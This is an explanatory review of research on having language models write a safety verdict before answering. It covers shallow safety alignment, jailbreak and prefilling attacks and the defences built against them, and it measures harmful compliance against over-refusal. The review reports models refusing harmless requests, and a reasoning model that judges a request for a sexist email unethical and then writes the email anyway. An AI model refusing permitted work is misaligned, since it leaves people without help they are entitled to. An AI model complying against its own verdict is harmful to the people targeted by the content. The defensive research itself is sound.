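# Writing a safety assessment before answering: how the design works, why it is used and how it fails

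## What it means to write a safety assessment before the reply

Some language models write a *safety assessment*, a statement of whether a request is safe, before they answer it. The assessment can be as long as a page of reasoning or as short as a word, a token or a bit. Its conclusion, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", is the *verdict*. Developers obtain the assessment by asking for it in a prompt, training the model to produce it, or building it into the software around the model. They want fewer harmful requests to succeed and, ideally, fewer harmless ones to be refused because of an alarming word. Some systems assess a draft answer, or an action the model is about to take, instead of the request.

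A verdict can influence the reply only if the model writes it first, because a language model produces text in order, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, write the probability of a whole text as the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Whatever the model has already written, including a verdict, is therefore input for what it writes next, just as the user's request is.

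Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a compact example of the format in *ShallowDefend*. They prompt the model to write two labelled lines before every reply. In one, the model states the user's underlying intent and whether fulfilling the request could cause real harm. In the other, it gives a decision, COMPLY or REFUSE. They also ask the model to keep its reply consistent with the decision.

Call the request x, the assessment a and the reply y. Then

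p(y|x) = Σₐ p(a|x) · p(y|x,a)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular assessment when it receives this request. The second is the chance of a particular reply when the input contains both the request and that assessment. The sum runs over every assessment the model could have written, though in practice it writes only one. Hu and colleagues use the same formula for the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. They argue that the split helps when each factor is easier to model than the direct step from x to y. For safety, the hope is that judging possible harm is easier than working out the whole reply.

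The second factor still contains x, because the request is still present when the model starts answering, so the assessment influences the reply without fully determining it. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) studies a special case in which the reasoning does fully determine the answer: if the text ends with "The answer is (a)", the answer is (a), whatever the question was.

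A model's reply can depart from the decision line before it, although Ma and colleagues call that line "binding" because the reply comes after it. In their own experiment, they replaced the model's deliberation on 104 harmful requests with a standard text ending in a label they chose, and let the model write only the reply. When the label was REFUSE, even models without the researchers' training gave a safe reply every time. When it was COMPLY, the untrained models' safety collapsed, but the trained ones stayed far safer, and one did about as well as when it chose its own label. The trained models often refused harmful requests even after a COMPLY label, which is a welcome departure from it.

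### Three places to put the judgement

The usual alternative is *refusal-only training*, in which developers train a model to refuse harmful requests without first writing an assessment. They use *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model imitates example outputs, or *reinforcement learning*, where a scoring rule rates the model's own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Another option is a *guard model*, a classifier separate from the answering model that judges a request, reply or action. The table compares both alternatives with an assessment that the answering model writes as part of its own output.

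| | Refusal-only training | Guard model outside | Assessment inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The answering model, without writing anything down | A separate classifier | The answering model, in writing |
| When | As the reply begins | Before, during or after the reply | Before the reply |
| On what information | The request and the conversation | Whatever text the developer passes to it | The request and the conversation, but no reply yet |
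| If the judgement is ignored | No separate judgement exists to ignore; a reply that opens helpfully tends to continue that way | The surrounding software can block the reply whatever the answering model wrote | The reply contradicts the verdict, and nothing stops it unless some other component reads the verdict |

A guard model has the advantage in the last row, since ordinary code can enforce its verdict. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a guard that flags a reply only after the model has finished it may act too late, because the user may already have the text.

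### How deep refusal-only training goes

Much of the interest in written assessments goes back to a finding about refusal-only training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. These stock openings accounted for most of the model's safety. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

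They also measured how far the trained model's predictions had moved from the base model's at each token of a harmful answer. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how replies begin. Once a reply had started to comply, for whatever reason, the trained model behaved much like the base model.

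Qi and colleagues traced this to the training data. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the bad openings that could be penalized. To fix this, they trained on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. After this training, the share of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place.

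Later work has explained the pattern further and found it in newer models. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that a base model can already continue a refusal competently once one has begun. The later tokens of a refusal are therefore easy to predict and leave little error for training to correct, so the learning signal is concentrated in the first tokens. The proof assumes near-certain continuations, but measured probabilities for the exact next token are closer to one half, which the researchers take as support for a weaker version of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the imbalance also arises because early tokens are context for everything after them, so the parameters behind them receive training signal from many positions at once.

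Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that starting a reply with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. Training on recovery examples of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed delayed the failure but didn't prevent it, and those models' refusal rates were down to about 40% at 500 tokens.

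*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct kept their safety performance after researchers deactivated neurons that reasoning tasks depend on. The researchers conclude that refusal does not rely on deep reasoning. Both models are small and old, and the evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict something about its behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about the replies themselves.

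Ma and colleagues think that writing an assessment first moves the effect of training deeper into the output. They report that the difference between their trained and untrained models spreads over the positions of the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The measurement is fairly indirect, because they scored every model on a reply from the base model, which contains no assessment, and then marked the decision's usual position on the same axis. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that its trained models differ strongly from the base model throughout safety-related outputs but only a little on general ones. For *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a reasoning trace before answering, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that the choice between refusing and complying can form anywhere along the trace. In ordinary models,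 it forms at the boundary between prompt and reply.

### Arguments for writing it inside

The most interesting argument is that the model often already has the relevant knowledge but fails to act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of three open models at two points: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the full prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction. At the first point, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmful instructions that the model went on to accept were still mostly in the harmful group at the first point, and harmless instructions that it refused were mostly in the harmless group.

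To test whether harmfulness and refusal are separate signals in a model, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model ordinarily answers no. Its answer changed to yes when they shifted its activations along the harmfulness direction, but stayed no when they shifted them along the refusal direction. A model can therefore register a request as harmful and still comply, or register it as harmless and still refuse. A written assessment may bring the harmfulness signal into the text before the reply starts, although the experiment does not establish that what a model writes will match what its activations encode.

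Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, make a similar argument using training results. They had a model reason about safety before answering, and rewarded it for following the format, refusing correctly and answering harmless requests helpfully. They didn't score the reasoning itself, and their only safety data were yes-or-no labels on the prompts. Fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning brought large improvements. They take this as a sign that training drew out an understanding the model already had. That's a reasonable interpretation, but a short run can also teach a model which prompts the labels mark as harmful.

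People and programs can also read a written assessment. In one version of their method, Ma and colleagues score the model on whether its label matches the known nature of the conversation and require only that some reply follows, so no second model has to judge the reply. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of six outside judges who saw only the replies. The labels agreed only moderately with the judges, about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

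An assessment can also be more detailed than a yes or no. If it identifies which part of a request is dangerous, the reply can help with the rest. Ma and colleagues tried adding a third label, SAFE-REDIRECT, for replies that steer towards something harmless, with mixed results. On Qwen3-8B, the three-label version refused fewer harmless requests than the two-label one but was less safe (87.6% safe replies on average against 93.4%). On Llama-3.1-8B, it was safer, but its conversations scored lower for quality. The two versions also used different rewards, so these differences can't be attributed to the extra label alone.

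### Arguments against

Writing an assessment uses extra tokens, even when the request is harmless. *DRAFT* (2026), which concerns safety judgements on the actions of AI agents, criticises written rationales for this reason and because the verdict can shift with the style of the rationale. It proposes keeping the intermediate reasoning in the model's activations instead, which saves tokens but leaves no written reason to read.

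Over-refusal seems to be the more serious drawback. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Ma and colleagues' two-label training raised this rate from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3-8B. On a second such test, both models ended above 54%. Ma and colleagues describe the drawback as modest, which seems generous given these rates. The format alone is not the main cause, since Llama's rate on XSTest was 8.0% with the prompt and no training.

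An early verdict is useful because it influences the reply that follows, but this also means that a mistaken verdict can do more harm. Lyu and colleagues describe a general tendency of language models to continue in whatever direction a text has taken, so a reply that follows "this request is harmless" tends to treat the request as harmless. Ma and colleagues saw this by chance when they sampled many replies to the same harmful requests from the untrained Llama model, which nearly always wrote REFUSE. In the few samples where it wrote COMPLY, about two-thirds of the replies were harmful, compared with effectively none of the others.

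The last objection is that the stated reason may not be the real one. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points to evidence that researchers can decode the final answer to many easier reasoning problems from activations at the very start of the trace. Later reasoning would then partly justify a choice already made. However, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that holding a trace fixed makes the outcome much less variable, so the trace must partly determine the decision. The reasoning and the answer can also diverge at the end of the trace. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe to estimate how strongly a model leans towards refusing, and found that the score drops sharply just before the answer in poorly aligned reasoning models, but drops little or not at all in better-aligned ones.

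In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, most of the protection came from the decision line, and the written assessment mainly helped the model choose the right decision. They trained one model to write only the assessment and another to write only the decision. The model without the decision was less safe on every test, and against attacks written by people it did worse than the original model, which had no defence. The model without the assessment lost far less, mostly by refusing more harmless requests.

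### Detection and adherence

This kind of system can fail because the assessment is wrong or because the reply does not follow it. *Detection* is how often the assessment labels a harmful request as harmful. *Adherence* is how often the reply follows the verdict. Together they determine the *harmful compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, which many papers call the attack success rate.

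The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose detection is 95%, adherence to a "harmful" verdict is 98%, and the model complies whenever the verdict is "harmless". Of all harmful requests, 95% receive the right verdict and the model fulfils 2% of those anyway. The other 5% get through on a wrong verdict. Harmful compliance is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

This is the earlier factorisation with only two possible assessments. Now let adherence fall to 80% and leave the judgement as good as before:

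0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.24, or 24%.

The two cases need different fixes. At 98% adherence, most harmful compliance comes from missed requests, and raising detection to 99% would cut it from 6.9% to about 3%. At 80% adherence, the same improvement would cut it only from 24% to about 21%.

If the assessment wrongly calls 5% of harmless requests harmful, and the model refuses 98% of the time after writing that verdict, the over-refusal rate is 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9%. Even a rate this low can produce many wrongful refusals when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the model fulfils about 7 harmful requests and refuses about 485 harmless ones.

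Two of the assumptions are too simple because the request is still in the input when the model writes its reply. The model may refuse even after a "harmless" verdict, as the trained models did under a forced COMPLY. If it refused 60% of the harmful requests that the assessment missed, the harmful compliance rate would fall from 6.9% to 3.9%. It may also override a false alarm more readily than a correct one, which would lower over-refusal without changing harmful compliance. Measuring only the final replies cannot separate these possibilities. For example, a harmful compliance rate of 24% is consistent with either 95% detection and 80% adherence or 76% detection and perfect adherence.

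## One sentence on harmfulness, first prompted and then trained

The simplest way to get a safety assessment is to ask for one in the prompt. Developers can do this without access to the model's parameters, so it also works on commercial models they can reach only through an interface. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used such a prompt against *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request or surround it with other instructions so that a safety-trained model fulfils it. They thought jailbreaks work because training gives a model two goals, helpfulness and safety, without making clear which comes first.

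The prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives one example of a harmless question with a helpful answer and one of a harmful question with a refusal. The model first writes whether following the user's instruction would break the safety-first rule, under the label "[Internal thoughts]", and then writes its reply under "[Final response]". Developers can hide the internal thoughts from users.

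### What the internal thoughts add

The researchers combined 20 harmful questions with 50 jailbreak prompts and had a trained classifier judge the 1,000 replies. ChatGPT's harmful compliance rate fell from 66.4% to 3.6%, and GPT-4's fell from 48.3% to 3.1%. When they removed only the internal thoughts from ChatGPT's prompt, the rate was 10.5%. The instruction and the examples therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and the written thoughts prevented about two-thirds of the harmful replies that remained.

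The benefit depended on the kind of jailbreak. Against prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a role, harmful compliance was 25.0% without the thoughts and 2.5% with them. Against strings of text that a computer had optimised to defeat safety training, it was 1.2% without the thoughts and 5.0% with them, a difference of only three replies out of 80. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that these strings add little meaning to the request, so an analysis has less to uncover.

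The prompt also worked less well on weaker models. Compliance fell from 57.8% to 35.0% for Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, and from 68.2% to 19.2% for the larger Vicuna-33B. The researchers attributed this difference to the larger model's better ability to follow instructions.

They also trained the behaviour into Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Each harmful request appeared in two training examples, one with the safety-first rule and a refusal, and the other with a helpfulness-first rule and a harmful answer. If every example had used the same rule, the model could have learned to ignore the rule and copy the replies. ChatGPT wrote the internal thoughts for these examples. Developers would always supply the safety-first rule when using the trained model.

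The thoughts mattered more here. The 7B model's harmful compliance was 4.6% with them and 15.1% without, and the 13B model's was 6.6% with them and 14.4% without. Ordinary training on refusals left the two models at 18.7% and 20.3%. Most of the gain came from kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data. On one of these, the 7B model complied 9.4% of the time with the thoughts and 53.8% without. On a kind the training data covered, it did slightly worse with them (4.2% against 1.7%). A written analysis seems most useful when the prompt is unfamiliar, since a model can learn to refuse familiar prompts directly.

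### Asking for the user's intention

In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) prompted the model in two turns. In the first, the model identifies the essential intention behind the user's request, considering safety, ethics and legality, without answering it. In the second, it is instructed to answer with that intention in mind and follow its own safety rules. The researchers reasoned that a jailbreak draws the model's attention to an elaborate scenario and away from the harmful question inside it.

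Across eight models, average harmful compliance fell by 48.2 percentage points. Vicuna-7B went from 79.0% to 2.9%, while a check that only asked the model whether the request was harmful left it at 48.6%. The extra turn raised Vicuna-7B's average time per request from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. A one-turn version asks for the intention and the reply together. On one set of jailbreaks, it left Vicuna-7B at 5.5%, compared with 0.3% for the two-turn version. ChatGLM-6B, a weaker model, complied 39.0% of the time with one turn and 6.1% with two, so almost all of the benefit for that model depended on the separate turn.

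To test how much the content of the analysis matters, the researchers replaced every stated intention with either the word "[secret]" or random tokens. Harmful compliance rose but stayed below 10%, far less than without the defence. They attribute this to the format of the exchange, and compare it to the finding that examples in a prompt can help a model even when their labels are wrong. The second turn also still included a reminder of the model's safety rules, but a reminder alone is a much weaker defence. On the same set of jailbreaks, a method that only reminds the model to be safe had harmful compliance rates of 41.3% on Vicuna-7B and 52.5% on Vicuna-13B. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from having the model address the request in a separate step before answering, whatever it writes in that step.

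A correct analysis did not guarantee a safe reply either. Several models identified the intention nearly every time, yet their rates of harmful compliance ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat. Both measurements are rough, but these models seem to have been similarly good at detecting the intention and to have differed in how well they acted on it. The researchers counted an intention as identified whenever the first turn began with the required phrase, having found that such descriptions were usually right. For most of their tests, they counted a reply as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal" and "unethical", so a reply that called a request unethical and then fulfilled it would count as safe.

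In *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues later tested intention analysis on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with six kinds of attack. Harmful compliance ranged from 3.7% to 24.3% with the one-turn version and from 1.0% to 13.3% with the two-turn version. They attribute the method's weakness to putting the instruction to analyse in the same prompt as the user's request, where a user can tell the model to disregard the instruction. In one of their two-turn cases, the model wrote harmful text in its analysis, then refused in the second turn. Hiding the first turn would have kept that text from the user, but it doesn't help when the final reply is harmful.

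Chen and colleagues are promoting a rival defence, which stops the reply partway through if the model's activations suggest that the request is harmful. It did better than two-turn intention analysis on four of the six kinds of attack and slightly worse on the other two.

### Reasoning models that recognise harm and still comply

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting reasoning models for a safety assessment does not work reliably, even though these models already write at length before they answer. The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, studied seven open reasoning models. Five were distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces. The other two belonged to the S1 family.

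They first tested whether these models could recognise harmful requests. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and wrote the start of its reasoning trace, ending with "I think this query is". They then compared the scores that the model gave to two possible next words, "harmful" and "benign". If the scores are h and b, the probability of "harmful", considering only those two words, is

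p(harmful) = eʰ / (eʰ + eᵇ).

The researchers summarised the results with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher probability of "harmful" than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The reasoning models came close to 1, and so did six ordinary models trained to follow instructions. But when the researchers asked the models to reply to the harmful requests, only the reasoning models complied at high rates.

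This measure does not depend on where the line between "harmful" and "benign" falls. A model that gave the word "harmful" a probability of 0.4 for every harmful request and 0.1 for every harmless one would score 1, even though "benign" would always be the more likely word. The result is good evidence that the models have the information, in line with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models can register harm and still comply, but it is weaker evidence that they would write the correct verdict.

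Next, In and colleagues prompted the reasoning models for an assessment with two one-turn versions of intention analysis. In one, they told the model in the user's message to decide whether the instruction was harmful and not to comply if it was. In the other, they wrote the opening of the reasoning trace themselves, stating that the model would first consider whether the instruction was harmful and would not respond if it was. With both versions, the models still complied with harmful instructions at a substantial rate.

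In one of their examples, a user asked S1-3B for a sexist email about a female colleague. After the prewritten opening, the model wrote that such content was inappropriate, could amount to harassment, and would be unethical and illegal. It then noted that the user had asked for the email, said it did not condone such behaviour, and wrote a sample anyway. This is a failure of adherence, because the assessment was correct and the trace began with a commitment to refuse.

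The researchers blame the way these models learned to reason. Their training traces come largely from mathematics and programming, where a trace restates the problem and then works towards a solution. A model that has learned this pattern treats a harmful request as another problem to solve, and continues towards an answer even when it notes that the request is harmful.

### Training the sentence in

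Their remedy, AltTrain, changes the pattern through supervised fine-tuning. Every training example follows the same three steps:

1. **Restate the problem.** The trace opens with the first sentence of R1's own trace for the same request. In a sample of 1,000 R1 traces, the opening section restated or interpreted the problem in 985.
2. **Assess it.** The next sentence begins "I think this instruction is harmful because" or "I think this instruction is not harmful because", and completes the reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these sentences for the training data.
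3. **Stop or solve.** After a "harmful" verdict, the trace ends with a sentence stating that no further consideration is necessary. After a "not harmful" verdict, it continues with the rest of R1's reasoning and the final answer.

In and colleagues picked about 900 harmful and 100 benign training requests at random from an existing collection called SafeChain. The harmful examples end with the stop sentence, because the researchers left out the answers to save tokens. They report that this harmed neither safety nor reasoning. In their published cases, the trained model still writes a short apology and declines. Presumably it had already learned how to refuse, and only needed to learn when to stop reasoning.

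The examples average 167 tokens, and training an 8B model took about an hour on one graphics processor. In use, the trained models averaged 69 tokens per query, far fewer than the other trained models in the comparison, which often reasoned at length about requests they could have refused at once.

One method they compared with AltTrain is *direct refusal*, a form of refusal-only training for reasoning models. It replaces the reasoning in the harmful examples with a statement such as "I should not answer this question". The table shows harmful compliance averaged over six test sets, over-refusal on XSTest, and average accuracy on three mathematics tests and a coding test. All the models are distilled versions of R1. Each cell lists results for the untrained model, direct refusal and AltTrain, in that order.

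| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 69.8 / 7.5 / 4.5 | 2.0 / 72.4 / 69.6 | 36.1 / 35.4 / 36.3 |
| 7B | 82.2 / 6.8 / 14.3 | 0 / 29.2 / 31.6 | 72.6 / 55.8 / 69.5 |
| 8B | 83.5 / 10.6 / 4.8 | 0.4 / 18.8 / 14.0 | 58.1 / 54.1 / 59.8 |
| 14B | 78.8 / 11.5 / 6.4 | 0.8 / 14.8 / 20.8 | 74.4 / 71.9 / 74.6 |
| 32B | 82.5 / 6.7 / 3.7 | 0 / 15.6 / 11.2 | 76.0 / 75.7 / 78.0 |

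For the 8B model, AltTrain is better than direct refusal on all three measures. It cuts the model's harmful compliance from 83.5% to 4.8% but raises over-refusal from 0.4% to 14.0%. The rise in reasoning accuracy, from 58.1% to 59.8%, is probably noise, because one of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems and one more correct answer on it accounts for half of the rise.

The results for the other model sizes are less consistent. With direct refusal, the 7B model complies with harmful requests less than half as often as with AltTrain, and the 14B model refuses fewer harmless requests. AltTrain's most reliable advantage is preserving reasoning. Direct refusal lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 72.6% to 55.8%, mainly because its coding score fell from 77.4% to 31.1%.

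The full SafeChain method trains on 40,000 examples of R1's own reasoning, filtered for safety by a guard model, but it still left the 8B model at 71.6% harmful compliance. Those examples keep the usual pattern of restating and solving, so the result supports the researchers' view that the pattern of reasoning matters. It doesn't establish their claim that the pattern is the root cause, because direct refusal also cuts harmful compliance sharply without any assessment.

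### Removing one step at a time

In and colleagues also trained models on examples that lacked one of the three steps, and on examples with a reworded stop sentence. Each cell gives the result for the 7B model first and the 8B model second.

| Training examples | Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 14.3 / 4.8 | 31.6 / 14.0 | 69.5 / 59.8 |
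| Without the restatement | 1.7 / 1.6 | 20.4 / 14.0 | 70.5 / 56.3 |
| Without the assessment | 31.5 / 15.6 | 18.8 / 19.8 | 71.5 / 59.4 |
| Without the stop-or-solve step | 8.5 / 4.1 | 45.2 / 18.0 | 64.7 / 59.3 |
| With a reworded stop sentence | 12.5 / 5.6 | 20.4 / 10.4 | 68.3 / 59.9 |

Removing the assessment reduces safety the most. Harmful compliance rises from 4.8% to 15.6% in the 8B model and from 14.3% to 31.5% in the 7B model, though both models still comply far less often than they did before training. Without the assessment, a harmful example consists of a restated request and a sentence that ends the reasoning, which is close to refusal-only training. In the 8B model, training lowers harmful compliance by 68 percentage points without the assessment and by 79 with it. The assessment therefore adds 11 points to the reduction in the 8B model, and it adds 17 in the 7B model.

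The researchers included the restatement to protect reasoning. They had found that the models solved problems less well when a trace began directly with the assessment, perhaps because it differed too much from the traces they first learned from. The 8B results support including the restatement, since accuracy falls from 59.8% to 56.3% without it. But the 7B model reasons slightly better without the restatement, and it is also safer and refuses fewer harmless requests.

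The restatement increases harmful compliance in both models. One possible reason is that R1's opening sentences often begin "Okay, so I need to figure out how to", which already treats the request as a task to carry out. Lyu and colleagues found that models tend to continue in the direction a text has taken, so such an opening could make a "not harmful" verdict more likely.

The stop-or-solve step connects the verdict to the reply. Removing it makes little difference to the 8B model, but the 7B model then refuses 45.2% of the harmless requests and loses almost five points of reasoning accuracy. The step therefore mainly helps with harmless requests, by giving the model a clear way to carry on after a "not harmful" verdict.

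In and colleagues conclude that every step is essential, which is too strong for the 7B results. They also describe performance as consistent when they reword the stop sentence. Harmful compliance does change little, but over-refusal in the 7B model drops from 31.6% to 20.4%, so other differences of about 11 points in the table may not mean much. The assessment's large effect on harmful compliance is more reliable because it appears in both models.

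### How the mix of examples sets the threshold

The model has to judge each request as either harmful or not, and the training data affects which requests it judges harmful. The researchers varied the number of benign examples in the training set and measured the effect. Each cell again gives the 7B model first and the 8B model second.

| Benign examples | Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
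|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 / 1.6 | 84.4 / 84.8 |
| 10 | 5.6 / 2.1 | 78.0 / 52.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 / 3.7 | 51.6 / 25.2 |
| 100 | 14.3 / 4.8 | 31.6 / 14.0 |
| 500 | 73.4 / 73.8 | 2.0 / 0.8 |

When trained with no benign examples, the 8B model refuses 84.8% of XSTest's harmless requests but still scores 58.7% on mathematics and coding. It has learned to refuse almost anything that looks dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, but not to refuse everything. With 500 benign examples, over-refusal nearly disappears, but most of the protection is lost too. Harmful compliance is 73.8%, compared with 83.5% for the untrained model.

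Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why the mix matters. If a model learned to classify requests exactly from its training examples, then for a request x

P(harmful|x) / P(benign|x) = [p(x|harmful) / p(x|benign)] × [number of harmful examples / number of benign examples].

The first factor on the right compares how typical the request is of each group, and the second is the ratio of harmful to benign examples. If a borderline request is three times as typical of the benign group as of the harmful group, the first factor is 1/3. With 900 harmful and 100 benign examples, the second factor is 9, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "harmful" and the model refuses. With 500 of each, the second factor is 1, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "benign" and the model answers.

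A shift in the threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because it should mostly affect borderline requests, and a jump from 4.8% to 73.8% must include many that are plainly harmful. Length may also matter. A benign example contains R1's full reasoning and answer, while a harmful one has about three sentences, so 500 benign examples would supply most of the text that the model learns from. The model could then go back to solving whatever it receives. The published figures cover only the final replies, so they don't show whether the model writes the wrong verdict or writes the right one and complies anyway.

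The balance between harmful compliance and over-refusal also depends on which model writes the training assessments. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the 8B model's harmful compliance rose from 4.8% to 9.6%, while its over-refusal fell from 14.0% to 6.4%.

More data seems to ease the trade-off. With 3,000 training examples, over-refusal fell to 2.4% in both models. Harmful compliance was 4.7% in the 8B model and 10.4% in the 7B model, neither worse than with 1,000 examples. Moving a threshold normally improves one of these rates at the expense of the other, so the larger set probably taught the models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately. In and colleagues similarly attribute the improvement to the wider variety of both kinds of request in the larger set. This is their most encouraging result, but they tested it on only these two models.

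### Where the trained models still fail

Compliance varied widely between the test sets behind these averages. The 8B model complied with none of the 100 plain harmful requests in one set, but with 21.2% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. The 7B model complied with 36.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts and the 14B model with 26.0%. In the main tests, the models always picked the most likely next token. When the 8B model instead picked tokens with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, its average harmful compliance rose from 4.8% to 7.7%.

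They also tested conversations that begin innocently and become more harmful over several turns, using ten tasks and four sizes of model. AltTrain models gave a harmful reply in 6 of 40 conversations, compared with 21 for the untrained models. Models trained with STAR-1, a rival method that uses carefully selected examples of reasoning about safety policies, gave a harmful reply in 9. At the two smaller sizes, however, STAR-1 models had no failures and AltTrain models had three, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

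All these numbers depend on three language models that voted on whether each reply complied. When the researchers compared the votes with human labels, the judges had identified 92% of the replies that people considered compliant, and people agreed with 88% of the judges' "compliant" verdicts. That is accurate enough to show a fall from 83.5% to 4.8%, but not to rank methods a few points apart. The tested models are also small by current standards. The largest has 32 billion parameters, while the original R1, which was not tested, has 671 billion. Other researchers have retested R1-ACT, an earlier method from the same group, but the AltTrain results come from its developers.

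The published failures are mostly mistakes in the assessment. A trained 7B model labelled a question about making a toxic gas "not harmful" because the user presented it as educational, and answered it. It labelled "How can I kill a Python process?" potentially harmful, and refused. Both replies were consistent with the assessment, unlike S1-3B's reply to the request for a sexist email. This suggests that training has made models act on their assessments more reliably, and that the main remaining weakness is in recognizing harm, but a few selected examples are not enough to establish this. In and colleagues do not report how often their trained models write "harmful" and then comply.

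## A verdict in one token or one bit

AltTrain's training examples fixed how readily its models judged a request harmful, so changing this meant retraining them. If the verdict is a single token instead of a sentence, software can read the token's probability and act on it before the reply starts. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used this to make refusals adjustable after training.

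Researchers added a "refuse" token and a "respond" token to the vocabulary of Llama-3 8B. In the fine-tuning data, every refusal began with the refuse token and every other response with the respond token. The trained model begins each reply by predicting one of the two, then writes the rest with that token in its input.

The refusals in the main experiments came from CoCoNot, a dataset with about 10,000 requests that a model should turn down and about 1,000 similar-looking ones that it should answer. Only one of its five categories concerns safety. The others are incomplete requests, such as questions with a false premise; indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer; unsupported requests, which need abilities or information the model lacks; and humanizing requests, which ask for the model's opinions or feelings. Some refusals therefore only correct a mistake, such as the belief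 that George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*.

### Setting the threshold

The developer chooses a threshold between 0 and 1, and the software writes the refuse token whenever that token's probability is higher than the threshold. If the probability is 0.3 for some request, then with a threshold of 0.5 the model writes the respond token and answers, but with a threshold of 0.2 it refuses.

Choosing a threshold amounts to deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Let A be the cost of answering a request that the model should refuse, B the cost of refusing one that it should answer, and p the probability that refusing is right. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

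p × A > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (A + B).

A threshold of 0.5 weights a wrong answer and a wrong refusal equally, while a threshold of 0.2 weights a wrong answer four times as heavily as a wrong refusal.

This reasoning depends on p being accurate. Jain and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and observed refusal rates, and found 0.12 for the token and 0.27 for the replies. A standard correction that makes the probabilities less extreme reduced the 0.27 to 0.23. Developers are therefore safer measuring refusals at several thresholds than treating 0.3 as a 30% chance.

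A threshold also can't change how the model ranks requests. If a harmful request gets a score of 0.1 and a harmless one gets 0.4, any threshold low enough to refuse the first will refuse the second too. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires better training.

### One token for each kind of refusal

With a single refuse token, the threshold applies to every kind of refusal. Jain and colleagues therefore trained another version with five refuse tokens, one for each category of refusal, and one respond token. The developer selects some categories and sets a threshold for them. If the most probable refuse token belongs to a selected category and its probability exceeds the threshold, the model writes that token. Otherwise, the model writes whichever of the six tokens is most probable.

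For example, suppose the respond token has a probability of 0.6, the humanizing token has 0.25, and the other four share the rest. The model would normally answer, but it refuses if the developer sets a threshold of 0.1 on the humanizing category. If the safety token had the 0.25 instead, the model would still answer, because the developer selected only the humanizing category.

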